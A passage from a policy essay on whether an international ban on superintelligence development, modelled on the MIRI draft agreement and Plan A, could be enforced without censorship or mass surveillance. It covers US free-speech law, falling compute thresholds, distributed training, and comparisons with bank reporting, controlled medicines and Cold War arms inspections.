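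Encryption is an awkward comparison for supporters of a research ban. Officials warned that strong encryption would help criminals and foreign enemies, but it has been in use since then and the harm has been tolerable. Warnings about superintelligence could still be right, but judges will remember that governments have exaggerated the danger of publishing code before.

### What American courts would probably allow

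An order forbidding the publication of AI research would be a classic prior restraint, meaning that the government stops people from speaking instead of punishing them afterward. Mark and Scher explain that courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1971 it failed to show this for the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Scher also helped write the MIRI agreement, so this assessment does not come from an opponent of the ban.

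Signing a treaty wouldn't solve the problem, since American treaties are subject to the Constitution too. Based largely on Mark and Scher's analysis, the main measures would probably fare as follows:

| Measure | Likely result in an American court |
|---|---|
| Controls on chips | Allowed, because hardware is not speech |
| Licenses for training or releasing models | Probably allowed, if the standards are clear, decisions are quick and companies can appeal |
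| A ban on academics publishing training methods | Probably struck down without hard evidence of catastrophic harm |
| The same ban applied to company researchers | Uncertain, since courts may give commercial research less protection |
| Punishment for teaching a banned method | Untested |

The second and third rows differ because courts treat code differently depending on what they think it is for. People write and discuss training algorithms, so Mark and Scher expect courts to protect them as speech. Nobody discusses a model's weights one number at a time, so the weights look more like instructions to a machine. Since the Bernstein case, courts have often upheld rules aimed at what software does, including restrictions on code for making untraceable guns. The government's temporary ban on Claude Fable was this kind of rule, because it restricted a model but left researchers free to discuss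 how to build one.

The Supreme Court has occasionally let the government restrict teaching for national security reasons. In 2010 it upheld a law that barred a charity from training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, even though the government had not shown that any attack was imminent. Supporters of a ban might cite this case, but teaching a designated terrorist group is very different from teaching undergraduates.

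The biggest open question is whether a court would accept a danger that has not yet happened as grounds for censorship. Warren knew what hydrogen bombs could do because governments had exploded them. Mark and Scher had no comparable demonstration for AI when they wrote, and they found no clear precedent for censoring speech because of a speculative risk, even a risk of extinction. Prosecutors might also have to reveal a dangerous method at trial to prove that it was dangerous. Officials often avoid this problem with nuclear secrets by quietly disciplining leakers instead of prosecuting them.

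### Could the definition stay narrow?

MIRI hopes that its restrictions would do very little damage outside AI, but accepts that they might have to be fairly broad within it. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in a 2017 paper about translating between languages, shows why. The draft permits research on specific applications such as translation, so a lenient official would have approved the paper that MIRI uses as its example of a dangerous leap. Hardly anyone knew in 2017 where the paper would lead, so officials could have stopped it only by treating ordinary translation research as suspect.

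Safety research creates a similar problem. Krier argues that it is a mistake to separate safety work neatly from work that makes AI more capable, and Plan A makes the same point. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. MIRI wants a ban to give scientists time to learn how to control superintelligence, so a definition of banned research that scared them away from the subject would defeat much of the ban's purpose.

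The effect on academic and open-source work could be considerable, although nobody can measure it before a ban exists. Companies have lawyers to tell them what is allowed, but a graduate student or volunteer programmer facing severe penalties and rules that could change overnight would probably choose another topic. The draft also restricts methods for training a model across many scattered computers. People without a data center need these methods, so open-source developers would lose one of their more promising options. The Research Controls division would answer questions about what is legal, which would help if it replied quickly, but researchers might still hesitate to describe their best ideas to an office that could ban the work.

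Even a perfect definition might not be enough if AI starts doing the research. The Institute for Progress finds that the evidence points to rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but it is less sure how much automation would speed up AI development or how dangerous that would be. Three people directing thousands of AI agents could do the work of a large laboratory, and inspectors who relied on interviews and employment records would miss most of it. They would have to check what people ask models to do, which would raise privacy problems. But the agents would need a lot of chips, which are easier to find than a person working on paper.

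A government that wanted a ban but not censorship could drop the restrictions on teaching and publishing and keep some indirect controls on research. It could stop funding work it considers dangerous, and the inspectors who would already be approving every training run above 10^22 FLOP could refuse any that used a new method. American courts would be much more likely to accept this, and nobody would have to read scientists' email. But people could still develop new methods in small experiments and publish them, so the limits on computing would have to fall faster.

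## Would the controls have to tighten every year?

The controls would have to tighten if training methods kept improving. A limit of 16 H100s gives less protection each year as developers learn to train the same model with fewer chips. To maintain the original level of safety, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines, eventually including those in people's homes. This is the strongest technical argument that a ban leads to mass surveillance, because it holds even if every official is honest and every government cooperates. MIRI sets out much of this argument while defending its own draft.

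### From server rooms to gaming computers

MIRI relies on a historical estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Sixteen H100s would now take about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the ban's threshold. After one year of progress, they could train an equally capable model in 20 months. After five years, they would need 243 times less computing and could finish in about a week.

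To keep the original protection, officials would have to cut the size limit for unmonitored clusters to a third of its previous level each year. The limit would fall from 16 H100 chips to about five after one year, and to one after two and a half. If a powerful gaming computer has a fifth of an H100's computing power, the limit would reach it after four years. It would reach a laptop with a hundredth of an H100's computing power in less than seven.

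The limits on training runs would have to fall too. In a little over four years, the threshold for the ban would fall to 10^22 FLOP, which is now the threshold for reporting. The reporting threshold would fall to 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 can reach in three days.

Under the MIRI agreement, the head of the technical body could lower the training limits or the permitted cluster size through the same 30-day emergency rule that covers research. Monitoring training runs just below the limit would help inspectors see how quickly methods were improving despite the ban. Either the United States or China could veto raising a limit back up, so the limits would be easier to tighten than to relax.

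However, governments might not need to keep the original protection, because MIRI's limits include a margin of safety. If superintelligence would take 10,000 times the permitted amount of computation with today's methods, and methods became three times as efficient each year, it would take more than eight years to come within the limit. Governments could leave the rules unchanged for some of that time. But nobody knows whether 10,000 is close to the right number, so they would be using up a margin of unknown size.

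### Is threefold the right rate?

The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compared 231 models and found that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) gives a higher estimate, 4.5-fold, because it includes gains on practical tasks, such as software engineering, that come from later stages of training.

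Other measurements are lower. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives about 1.6-fold a year when the training data and model size stay the same. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, let the data change. They took the best publicly known training methods and the public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had cut the computing needed by a factor of 12 and better methods by a factor of 3.7, for a combined reduction of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

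These rates lead to very different schedules:

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Time until the 16-chip limit must fall to one chip | Time 16 chips would need, after five years of progress, for a job that takes five years now |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 5.9 years | 6 months |
| 1.9-fold | 4.4 years | 11 weeks |
| 3-fold | 2.5 years | 1 week |
| 4-fold | 2 years | 2 days |
| 4.5-fold | 1.8 years | 1 day |

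Even at the slowest rate, the limit would fall to a single H100 within six years. A ban that lasted only a few years might end before then, but MIRI expects to need one for decades.

The higher rates may exaggerate what a small hidden project could achieve. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods bring little or no benefit in small training runs and help more in larger ones. The largest companies would then gain more from these methods than someone with a few machines. This might be one reason Patel and Han found slower progress, since their biggest runs used only a hundred-thousandth of the computing that MIRI would permit. The argument is less reassuring about someone who runs a few chips for years and eventually uses a large total amount of computing.

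Cheaper hardware would bring more people under the rules even if the limits never changed. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of computing power falls by 30 per cent a year. If that continued, the equivalent of 16 H100s would fall from about $500,000 in 2025 to around $84,000 after five years and $14,000 after ten, a price some enthusiasts could afford.

### What OpenAI's new data show

In November 2026, OpenAI published data on pretraining that seem at first to make all these rates out of date. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which presented the data, Pachocki (2026) proposed that AI companies use loss as a shared measure for safety standards.

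*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) is an analysis for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It covers 13 models that OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. On a logarithmic scale, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Loss falls when a company uses more chips, better data or better methods. A graph of loss against time doesn't separate these causes, so it doesn't show that the computing needed to train a model is now falling sevenfold a year. The difference matters for a ban because limits on training would stop companies from using more chips, but better data and methods would still help anyone who was cheating.

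Under extreme assumptions, the computing needed would fall about 2,400-fold a year, and the 16-chip limit would have to drop to one chip in about four months. The assumptions are that the old slope represented threefold progress, that an equal fall in loss always represents an equal gain in efficiency, and that none of the acceleration came from using more chips. There is little reason to believe any of them. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the company's progress in those years came from later stages of training, so the old slope is a poor baseline.

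In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied the backlog of research at once, and moved to larger training runs. If so, the steep part of the graph reflects that backlog, and projecting it forward would be a mistake. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, only that other explanations should have to be more convincing.

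Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the graph could also be partly an artifact of how OpenAI measured loss. The sample of code was small, and OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. As another reason for caution, METR noted on 5 December that two broader measures of AI ability don't show the same break, possibly because models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

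Loss can also understate progress. Kaplan (2026) emphasizes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The MIRI agreement counts reinforcement learning as training, so its limits would apply, but inspectors who judged progress by loss alone would have missed that gain.

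The new data therefore don't supply a better number than threefold, but they make it harder to trust any fixed timetable for lowering the limits, since a company's models can improve suddenly after years of slow change. A METR employee, speaking personally, thought that more efficient use of computing accounted for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, the kind of progress that a limit on chips can't stop is becoming more important.

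Governments could try to limit loss directly by banning any model that predicts text too well, no matter how few chips it took to train. Officials then wouldn't have to lower the limit whenever methods improved. But they could test only the models they knew about, and would still have to search ever smaller machines for the others. Companies would also have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, as Lorica notes.

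### Barnett's case against an indefinite pause

Matthew Barnett, one of the writers Belrose cited in 2023, based an argument about political power on falling training costs. He was uncertain about a brief pause but thought an indefinite one would probably do more harm than good. He thought a brief pause could easily become indefinite because nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI is safe.

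Barnett inferred from an estimate of the human brain's computing power that people should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP. That much computing cost around $1 million at the time, and MIRI's ban would begin at the same level. The price of computing had halved every two or three years since 1945. Even if an international ban raised hardware costs elevenfold, Barnett estimated, about a decade of further progress could bring them back down.

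Better algorithms would make the problem worse. Barnett thought they came mostly from small experiments and published ideas, so stopping them would take unprecedented global monitoring and limits on what people normally consider free speech. Countries would also have a strong motive to break the pause. Governments can't eliminate tax havens, and Barnett expected AI to offer a country far greater wealth than low taxes do. He concluded that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he said he was unsure.

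The argument depends heavily on progress continuing at its old pace during the pause. Hardware might get cheaper more slowly if governments controlled the factories and restricted chip design, and algorithms might improve more slowly if companies weren't paying for large experiments. The comparison with tax havens is also weak. Governments that believed superintelligence could kill everyone would try much harder to stop a country from building it than to stop a tax haven, which costs them money.

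Barnett is right that the length of a ban matters a great deal. A ten-year ban could end before home computers became dangerous, but anyone planning a permanent one would have to assume that they eventually will. The objection that controls would keep tightening is therefore harder to answer for supporters of a permanent ban, such as Sanders and Casar, than for those who want a few years' delay. Barnett would have preferred a police state to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but in 2023 he didn't think the evidence of danger was strong enough.

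### Can many small machines replace a data center?

People might be able to train a dangerous model by linking many ordinary home computers, a method called distributed training. A hundred sites with 15 H100s each would all be under MIRI's size limit, but together their 1,500 chips could in theory reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three weeks.

MIRI tries to close this gap by counting chips as one cluster if they are networked to do a job together, wherever they are. It also counts any machines connected at more than 25 gigabits a second as one cluster, a threshold chosen because home internet connections are slower. The rule is clear enough, but inspectors would have trouble enforcing it because no single site would look unusual.

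For now, the world is protected because distributed training works badly. Chips waste a lot of time waiting for data from one another, and small chips have too little memory for large models. The largest successful decentralized run has reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a frontier model, according to Astral Codex Ten, and it used AI chips, not phones or laptops. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, more than even the Chinese government could organize in secret.

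This is a good answer to people who think a ban would have to cover their phones from the first day, but it gets weaker as methods improve. At a threefold improvement each year, the same model would need only 0.02 to 0.04 per cent of the world's devices after five years. That would still be more than a million machines, too many for a hobbyist to gather, though perhaps not for a determined government.

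### What would stop the limits from falling?

MIRI has no plan for monitoring home computers, and it calls such monitoring "certainly not morally desirable" even if it were possible. Its draft therefore has to prevent the world from reaching the point where enforcing a ban would require it, and supporters of a ban have suggested four ways to do so.

The first is to restrict research so that methods improve more slowly. If restrictions cut the annual gain from threefold to 1.3-fold, the limit would fall from 16 chips to one over more than ten years instead of two and a half. This would require the controls on researchers' work, speech and privacy that MIRI proposes. Patel and Han's results suggest that those controls would also have to cover people who collect and filter training data, and MIRI's definition of restricted methods includes data. Patel and Han warn that better data may matter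 less for large models, and that much research on methods mainly made bigger training runs possible. Data work would be hard to police because it consists largely of trying different mixtures to see which works best, and AI models that remained legal might soon do that by themselves.

Reducing the supply of chips would restrict hardware instead of ideas. In the most drastic version, governments would dismantle existing AI chips and the factories that make them. MIRI thought a country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to stop it, but rejected the idea because people would lose the AI they already use.

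A milder version would stop making new AI chips and wait for the hidden ones to wear out, but this alone would be too slow. If half the hidden chips failed every three years while methods improved threefold annually, the remaining chips could do 2.4 times as much each year as the year before. They would become less dangerous only if research restrictions kept annual improvement below about 1.26-fold, so a ban that relied on a shrinking supply of chips would also need controls on research.

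Plan A proposes restricting consumer chips if they become a threat. Governments would act once production looked likely to reach about twice its current level, which Astral Codex Ten predicts for the mid-2030s unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth. They could cap total production and let manufacturers trade permits, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI. Nobody would need a license for a laptop, and a cap would mainly make new laptops more expensive.

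Redesigning consumer hardware is much less intrusive than watching what people do on their computers, but it has a drawback that Astral Codex Ten doesn't discuss. People would own machines built to block certain calculations, and a government that could demand one such restriction could demand others. Devices already in use would remain unrestricted for years, so the redesign would have to begin well before consumer hardware became dangerous.

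The last option is to end the ban before the controls become intolerable. Astral Codex Ten says that once people can train dangerous AI on hardware like a university's, a deal between governments that don't trust each other becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Keeping technology from reaching that point might require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general slowdown of economic progress. Plan A instead aims to achieve the deal's goals within a decade or two.

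This protects freedom best, but it gives safety researchers a deadline. MIRI thinks five years might not be enough to learn how to control superintelligence and wants governments to prepare for a much longer halt. If researchers missed the deadline, governments would have to choose between harsher surveillance and letting development resume before anyone knew how to do it safely. MIRI foresees leaders facing a version of this choice, weighing the risk that a secret project will succeed despite the ban against the risk of ending the ban and building superintelligence themselves.

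## Is this more intrusive than regulation that democracies already accept?

How harsh such controls would seem depends partly on what people already accept. In July 2026, Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that Americans already accept rules more intrusive than the chip controls in Plan A. Plan A lets AI development continue, so his argument needs some adjustment to support a ban.

### The cost of a rule and the cost of enforcing it

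Alexander distinguishes between the direct and indirect harms of a rule. A ban on cocaine directly harms people who enjoy cocaine. Enforcing it also brings no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches, and the illegal trade supports drug cartels. People who warn of a surveillance state are presumably worried about enforcement.

Plan A would require chip factories, the companies that buy AI chips and the data centers that host them to register and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips. Eventually the chips would run software that let either the United States or China halt them. Alexander guesses that all this would raise chip prices by a few per cent. He sees no reason why paperwork for a few large companies should threaten freedom when similar paperwork in other industries doesn't.

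Alexander's main comparison is with controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The factories and pharmacies that handle them must register, pass inspections and guard against theft, and pharmacies record each sale in a database open to every doctor in the state. A month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14. He is a psychiatrist and finds the system maddening because of the forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, but he doesn't think it has turned America into a panopticon.

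He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance to about the 95th. In a footnote, he says his own guess was from the 40th to the 75th, while a chip expert guessed from the 20th to the 95th and the AI model Claude Fable from the 60th to the 97th. The guesses differ even on how heavily regulated the industry is now, so the estimate supports little more than the rough claim that Plan A would add a lot of regulation, but within the range that American industries already face.

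A ban would have a much larger direct cost, because companies that exist to train bigger models would lose their main business. It would also be stricter than the regulation of medicines. Patients can get Xanax legally with a prescription, but under the MIRI agreement nobody could get permission for a training run above the limit. Sting operations and searches for hidden chips would look more like the policing of cocaine. However, far fewer people could break the law, because AI chips such as the H100 are much harder to produce than cocaine.

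### The loss of new open-weight models

Alexander concedes that Plan A has drawbacks. The most serious is that after 2030 the United States and China would stop companies from training new open-weight models.

He offers two reasons to think people would lose less than it seems. Recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and if training one costs $10 billion by 2030, companies may stop giving them away. Even without Plan A, governments may forbid open-weight models, because a company can't enforce safeguards on a model that other people run.

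Plan A would make companies publish their methods, so that others with enough chips could build comparable models. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. If one government censored its companies' models, people could in theory use a foreign one. Alexander is less optimistic, because the American government can threaten foreign companies until they block American users, and only people who knew how to disguise their location would get around the block.

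He is right that enforcing this rule would not require searching anyone's computer, since the rule would apply to the companies that do the training. But published methods are little use to someone who can't afford a data center, and a choice of competing companies can't fully replace a model that no company can withdraw. The argument that open-weight models may disappear anyway is also weaker than it sounds, because companies that stopped releasing them over the expense could start again when training got cheaper, while under a treaty two governments would first have to change their minds.

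### What American chip rules already require

Alexander points out that in January 2026 the Trump administration enacted five controls that sound like Plan A at its most overbearing. Chip makers must check who their customers are and make sure those customers check their own customers. They must also get assurances about transfers of model weights, report on physical security, and have an outside laboratory test the chips.

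The rule exists, but it is much narrower than Alexander implies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies to exports to China and Macau of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Officials used to presume that they would refuse these exports. They now consider each application separately if the exporter meets certain conditions, so Alexander's five controls are conditions for looser treatment. The exporter has to list remote users with ties to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The laboratory may test a sample from each shipment.

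The Bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, expected about 100 more license applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of paperwork. The estimate of hours seems far too low for applications that must document a foreign buyer's security and the state of the American chip market. Still, the rule covers only exports, so an American company buying the same chips for a data center in Ohio is exempt.

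A rule from November 2026 comes closer to what a ban would need. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center that will rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s. The rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt, so somebody has to find out what customers use the chips for.

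These rules show that a government can make chip makers and cloud companies investigate their customers without much fuss. Alexander, who tries to follow chip news, couldn't remember hearing about the January rule. But the rules target foreign customers, so they are weak evidence that Americans would accept inspections at home.

### Banks and pharmacies

Banking is a better comparison because its rules affect ordinary Americans. Alexander writes that his bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich and would alert the government if the seller were Iranian. He exaggerates, but the real system is extensive. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, financial institutions must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day and activity that looks suspicious.

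The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) collects the reports. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), about 335,000 institutions and other filers submit them, including 21.5 million reports on cash and 4.8 million on suspicious activity in fiscal year 2025. Staff at 464 agencies can search the database, and officials made more than 63.9 million searches.

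Drug controls cover even more registered people and businesses. The Drug Enforcement Administration has roughly two million registrants, most of them doctors and other individual prescribers.

| Rules | Who has to comply | Whose activities officials can see |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 chip rule | Exporters, with about 100 more applications a year | Chinese buyers and certain remote users |
| Controlled medicines | About 2 million registrants | Patients who fill prescriptions |
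| Bank reporting | About 335,000 filers | People who use a lot of cash or seem suspicious |
| Plan A's chip controls | Chip factories, large buyers and data centers | Companies, and possibly their users |

By this measure, counting chips is much less intrusive than the rules on medicine or banking, which require records of what millions of private individuals do. The last entry is uncertain, because if inspectors also checked how people use AI, Plan A could expose more of private life than a bank statement does.

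In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to a form of internal inspection when they promised outside evaluators "employee-like access." These evaluators could learn things that an inspector counting chips wouldn't need to know, which makes it harder for the companies to argue that they can't work with outsiders in the building. But the companies volunteered for this, while a treaty inspector would come whether or not they wanted one, perhaps on behalf of a rival government.

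### How bank reporting grew

Function creep is the main reason to doubt that chip controls would stay as Alexander describes them. Bank reporting is a good example because it expanded openly for decades.

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold for cash reports in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, calculated that an equivalent threshold in 2023 would have been about $72,880. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would have eliminated at least 90 per cent of the reports in every year since 2014. Because the threshold stayed the same, officials gained access to far more ordinary transactions.

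US financial reporting rules have expanded over time. According to FinCEN's timeline, securities brokers had to report suspicious activity from 2002 and currency dealers from 2003. That year, most financial institutions also had to set up programs to identify their customers. The Cato Institute's *Stacks of Paperwork* lists nine laws that built the system between 1970 and 2021. GAO's *Money Laundering* (1993) counts 9 million cash reports in 1992, nearly all filed by banks, and the annual total has since more than doubled. The cash report form now has 57 fields, including one for gender that about 60 per cent of law enforcement agencies rarely or never use. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Casting a Wide Net* argues that nothing in this history shows where the expansion should stop.

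The growth didn't depend on proof that the reports worked. Ten years after the Act, GAO found that attempts to show that the reports helped investigators had failed. Agencies now value them, and 11.7 per cent of the criminal investigations that the Internal Revenue Service opened in fiscal 2025 began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing. Yet from 2014 to 2023, law enforcement used FinCEN's main portal to look at only about 5.4 per cent of the cash reports.

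Congress ordered the Treasury to review the thresholds by January 2022, but the review still hadn't appeared by July 2024. The delay is a reason to doubt that scheduled reviews would restrain a chip authority. Some federal agencies also copy the data into their own systems, where 96 per cent of searches took place in fiscal 2025. The agencies had to keep logs, but GAO found that FinCEN didn't track how they used the copies. Anthony (2026), a Cato Institute critic, overstated a real weakness in telling a House committee that the Act suffers from a "complete lack of oversight".

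The reach of a fixed limit on chips would expand in the same way, but faster. Inflation took 51 years to reduce the real value of the $10,000 threshold by a factor of 7.3. If chip prices kept falling by 30 per cent a year, the cost of exceeding a 16-chip limit would fall by the same factor in less than six years. Regulators have never lowered the general nationwide threshold, although in March 2025 FinCEN cut it to $200 for money services businesses, such as check cashers, in parts of Texas and California. MIRI expects that the chip limit, by contrast, would have to be lowered everywhere as training methods improve.

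### How the phone records program ended

The government expanded its collection of phone records differently, through a secret interpretation of an existing law. Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let the FBI demand records relevant to a terrorism investigation. In 2006, a secret court accepted the argument that nearly all American phone records were relevant because a terrorist's calls might be among them. The National Security Agency then collected the numbers people called and the time and length of each call, but not what they said.

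The public found out about the program in June 2013, when the *Guardian* published a court order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, had leaked the order. In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

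A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 had never authorized the program. The section was about to expire, so Congress had to act, and it ended bulk collection that November. Phone companies then kept the records, and the agency requested those connected to particular suspects. Even this narrower system collected 534 million call records in 2017, counting duplicates, from 40 targets. The agency shut it down in 2019, and the legal authority lapsed in 2020.

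Function creep can be reversed, but in this case reversing it took a leak and a legal deadline. A treaty that allowed secret intelligence work would have the same weakness, because officials could broaden the meaning of words such as "cluster" or "research" without telling the public.

### Would chip controls spread too?

Access to bank and phone records spread partly because information about people is useful for many purposes. A report with a name and address can help the FBI, the tax authorities or a local detective, but a chip's serial number is of little use to any of them. A register limited to chips and their locations should therefore stay fairly narrow, but lists of cloud customers and records of what they do with AI would attract the same interest as bank and phone records.

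The chip industry's political power may also help limit regulation. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. After companies and American allies protested, the Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026. People whose banks report them have no comparable lobby. Still, Morrison Foerster says chip controls have generally expanded since October 2022, and the Bureau called its November rule "a logical extension of existing controls".

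Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether restrictions on AI chips would stay limited to those chips. One pointed out that the law often draws arbitrary lines. For example, American food inspectors tolerate an average of three rodent hairs in 100 grams of apple butter but not four, and enforcing that limit doesn't require a police state. Another replied that food makers can't charge more for extra rodent hair, whereas chip makers would have every reason to design the most powerful chip that fell just outside the rules. This commenter predicted that people would train AI on those chips and officials would widen the rules until they covered almost any computing device.

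Something like the first part of this has already happened. Nvidia designed slower chips for China to comply with the American limits of October 2022, and a year later officials changed the limits to cover them. The new limits also covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. That supports the second reader's prediction, although the rule restricted only exports, so gamers in the United States could still buy the card without a license. A limit well above anything people use at home would be safer, but MIRI's 16-chip limit leaves little room as prices fall.

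### Is existing surveillance a reason to accept more?

Alexander says his readers already live in a surveillance dystopia. As evidence, he cites a case from Canada, where a gunman killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI then disclosed that it had banned the killer's ChatGPT account months earlier. About a dozen employees had reportedly discussed whether to tell the authorities, but the company's leaders decided not to.

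One of his readers answered, "And that's a bad thing!" The reader already hated many government restrictions and didn't want more. The reply is fair, since people may tolerate a rule only because they don't know about it or can't get rid of it. Intrusions can also add up, since a government with both bank records and AI records learns more than it would from either alone.

Alexander's comparison works better as a test of consistency. Anyone who calls a register of data centers totalitarian should be at least as upset about bank reporting, and some critics are. The Cato Institute (2026) counted more than 28.7 million bank reports in fiscal 2025, or about 78,000 a day, and objected that most had nothing to do with suspected terrorism or trafficking.

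The writer Ramez Naam, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, objects more broadly that Plan A violates "at minimum the spirit of the 1st and 4th Amendments", which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. Naam accepts that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarianism but thinks it would produce it. Mowshowitz considers it hyperbole to liken limits on computing to the worst governments of the twentieth century. He also says that Naam is comparing Plan A with a world where unrestricted AI turns out fine. Naam says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of very rapid progress and a real risk of losing control, so the two disagree more about the danger than about how much freedom is worth.

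Some people want to wait for such evidence, and Alexander replies that governments would wait anyway. Even in Plan A's scenario, politicians take the idea seriously only in 2028 or 2029, when the danger is hard to miss. But waiting for an emergency risks function creep. Congress passed the Patriot Act, including Section 215, about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. If a ban is likely to come in a similar rush, people who worry about surveillance have good reason to help write its limits now, even if they hope those limits are never needed.

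## What did intrusive arms inspections do to national sovereignty?

An international ban on superintelligence would send foreign inspectors into private companies. Foreign inspectors have worked at missile plants, reactors and chemical factories since the Cold War, and no government lost its independence by agreeing to let them in. Host countries negotiated where inspectors could go and escorted them, and some stopped admitting them when relations soured. Iraq is the main exception, because it had to accept inspections after losing a war. This history should reassure people who worry about sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory. It is less reassuring about enforcement, because a ban could fail if a major power stopped cooperating.

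### The plan to put the atom under one owner

In January 1946, a committee advising the American secretary of state asked five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives, how the world could control atomic energy. The consultants unanimously concluded in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that inspection alone could not enforce a ban on atomic weapons. Historians usually call their work the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the head of the committee and the chairman of the consultants.

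A country making fuel for power stations goes through most of the same steps as a country making bombs, so inspectors would have to understand every plant as well as its operators did. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would question employees of every rank and check the whereabouts and employers of scientists, probably including students. Industrial secrets would be open to "prying", which Americans would probably hate as much as anyone. The consultants also doubted that talented people would want a job spent mostly looking for signs of bad faith.

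This is much the same complaint critics now make about a ban on superintelligence, but the consultants' solution was more centralized power. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would take over the dangerous activities, starting with uranium mining, and leave the safe ones to countries and companies. Inspectors would no longer have to work out what a national enrichment plant was for, because any such plant outside the Authority's control would be illegal. They thought this was feasible because atomic energy requires uranium, and wrote that the problem would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

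Their reasoning suggests that an authority that owns less has to inspect more. The MIRI agreement would leave chips with their owners, so it relies heavily on inspection. It does copy one advantage of the 1946 plan. Because it prohibits every training run above a certain size, inspectors who found one would not have to determine whether its purpose was peaceful.

In June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a revised version of the plan, adding that no country could veto the punishment of violators. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would give up its bombs in stages as international control took effect, but the Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first, and neither side moved in six months of debate. Ten of the 12 members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet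 Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

Soviet diplomats presented their opposition as a defense of sovereignty. In March 1947, Andrei Gromyko told the Security Council that the control body would have an unfriendly majority and that his country could not hand it the "fate of its national economy" (Wanganui Chronicle, *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, 1947). He also objected to giving inspectors unlimited access to equipment and operations.

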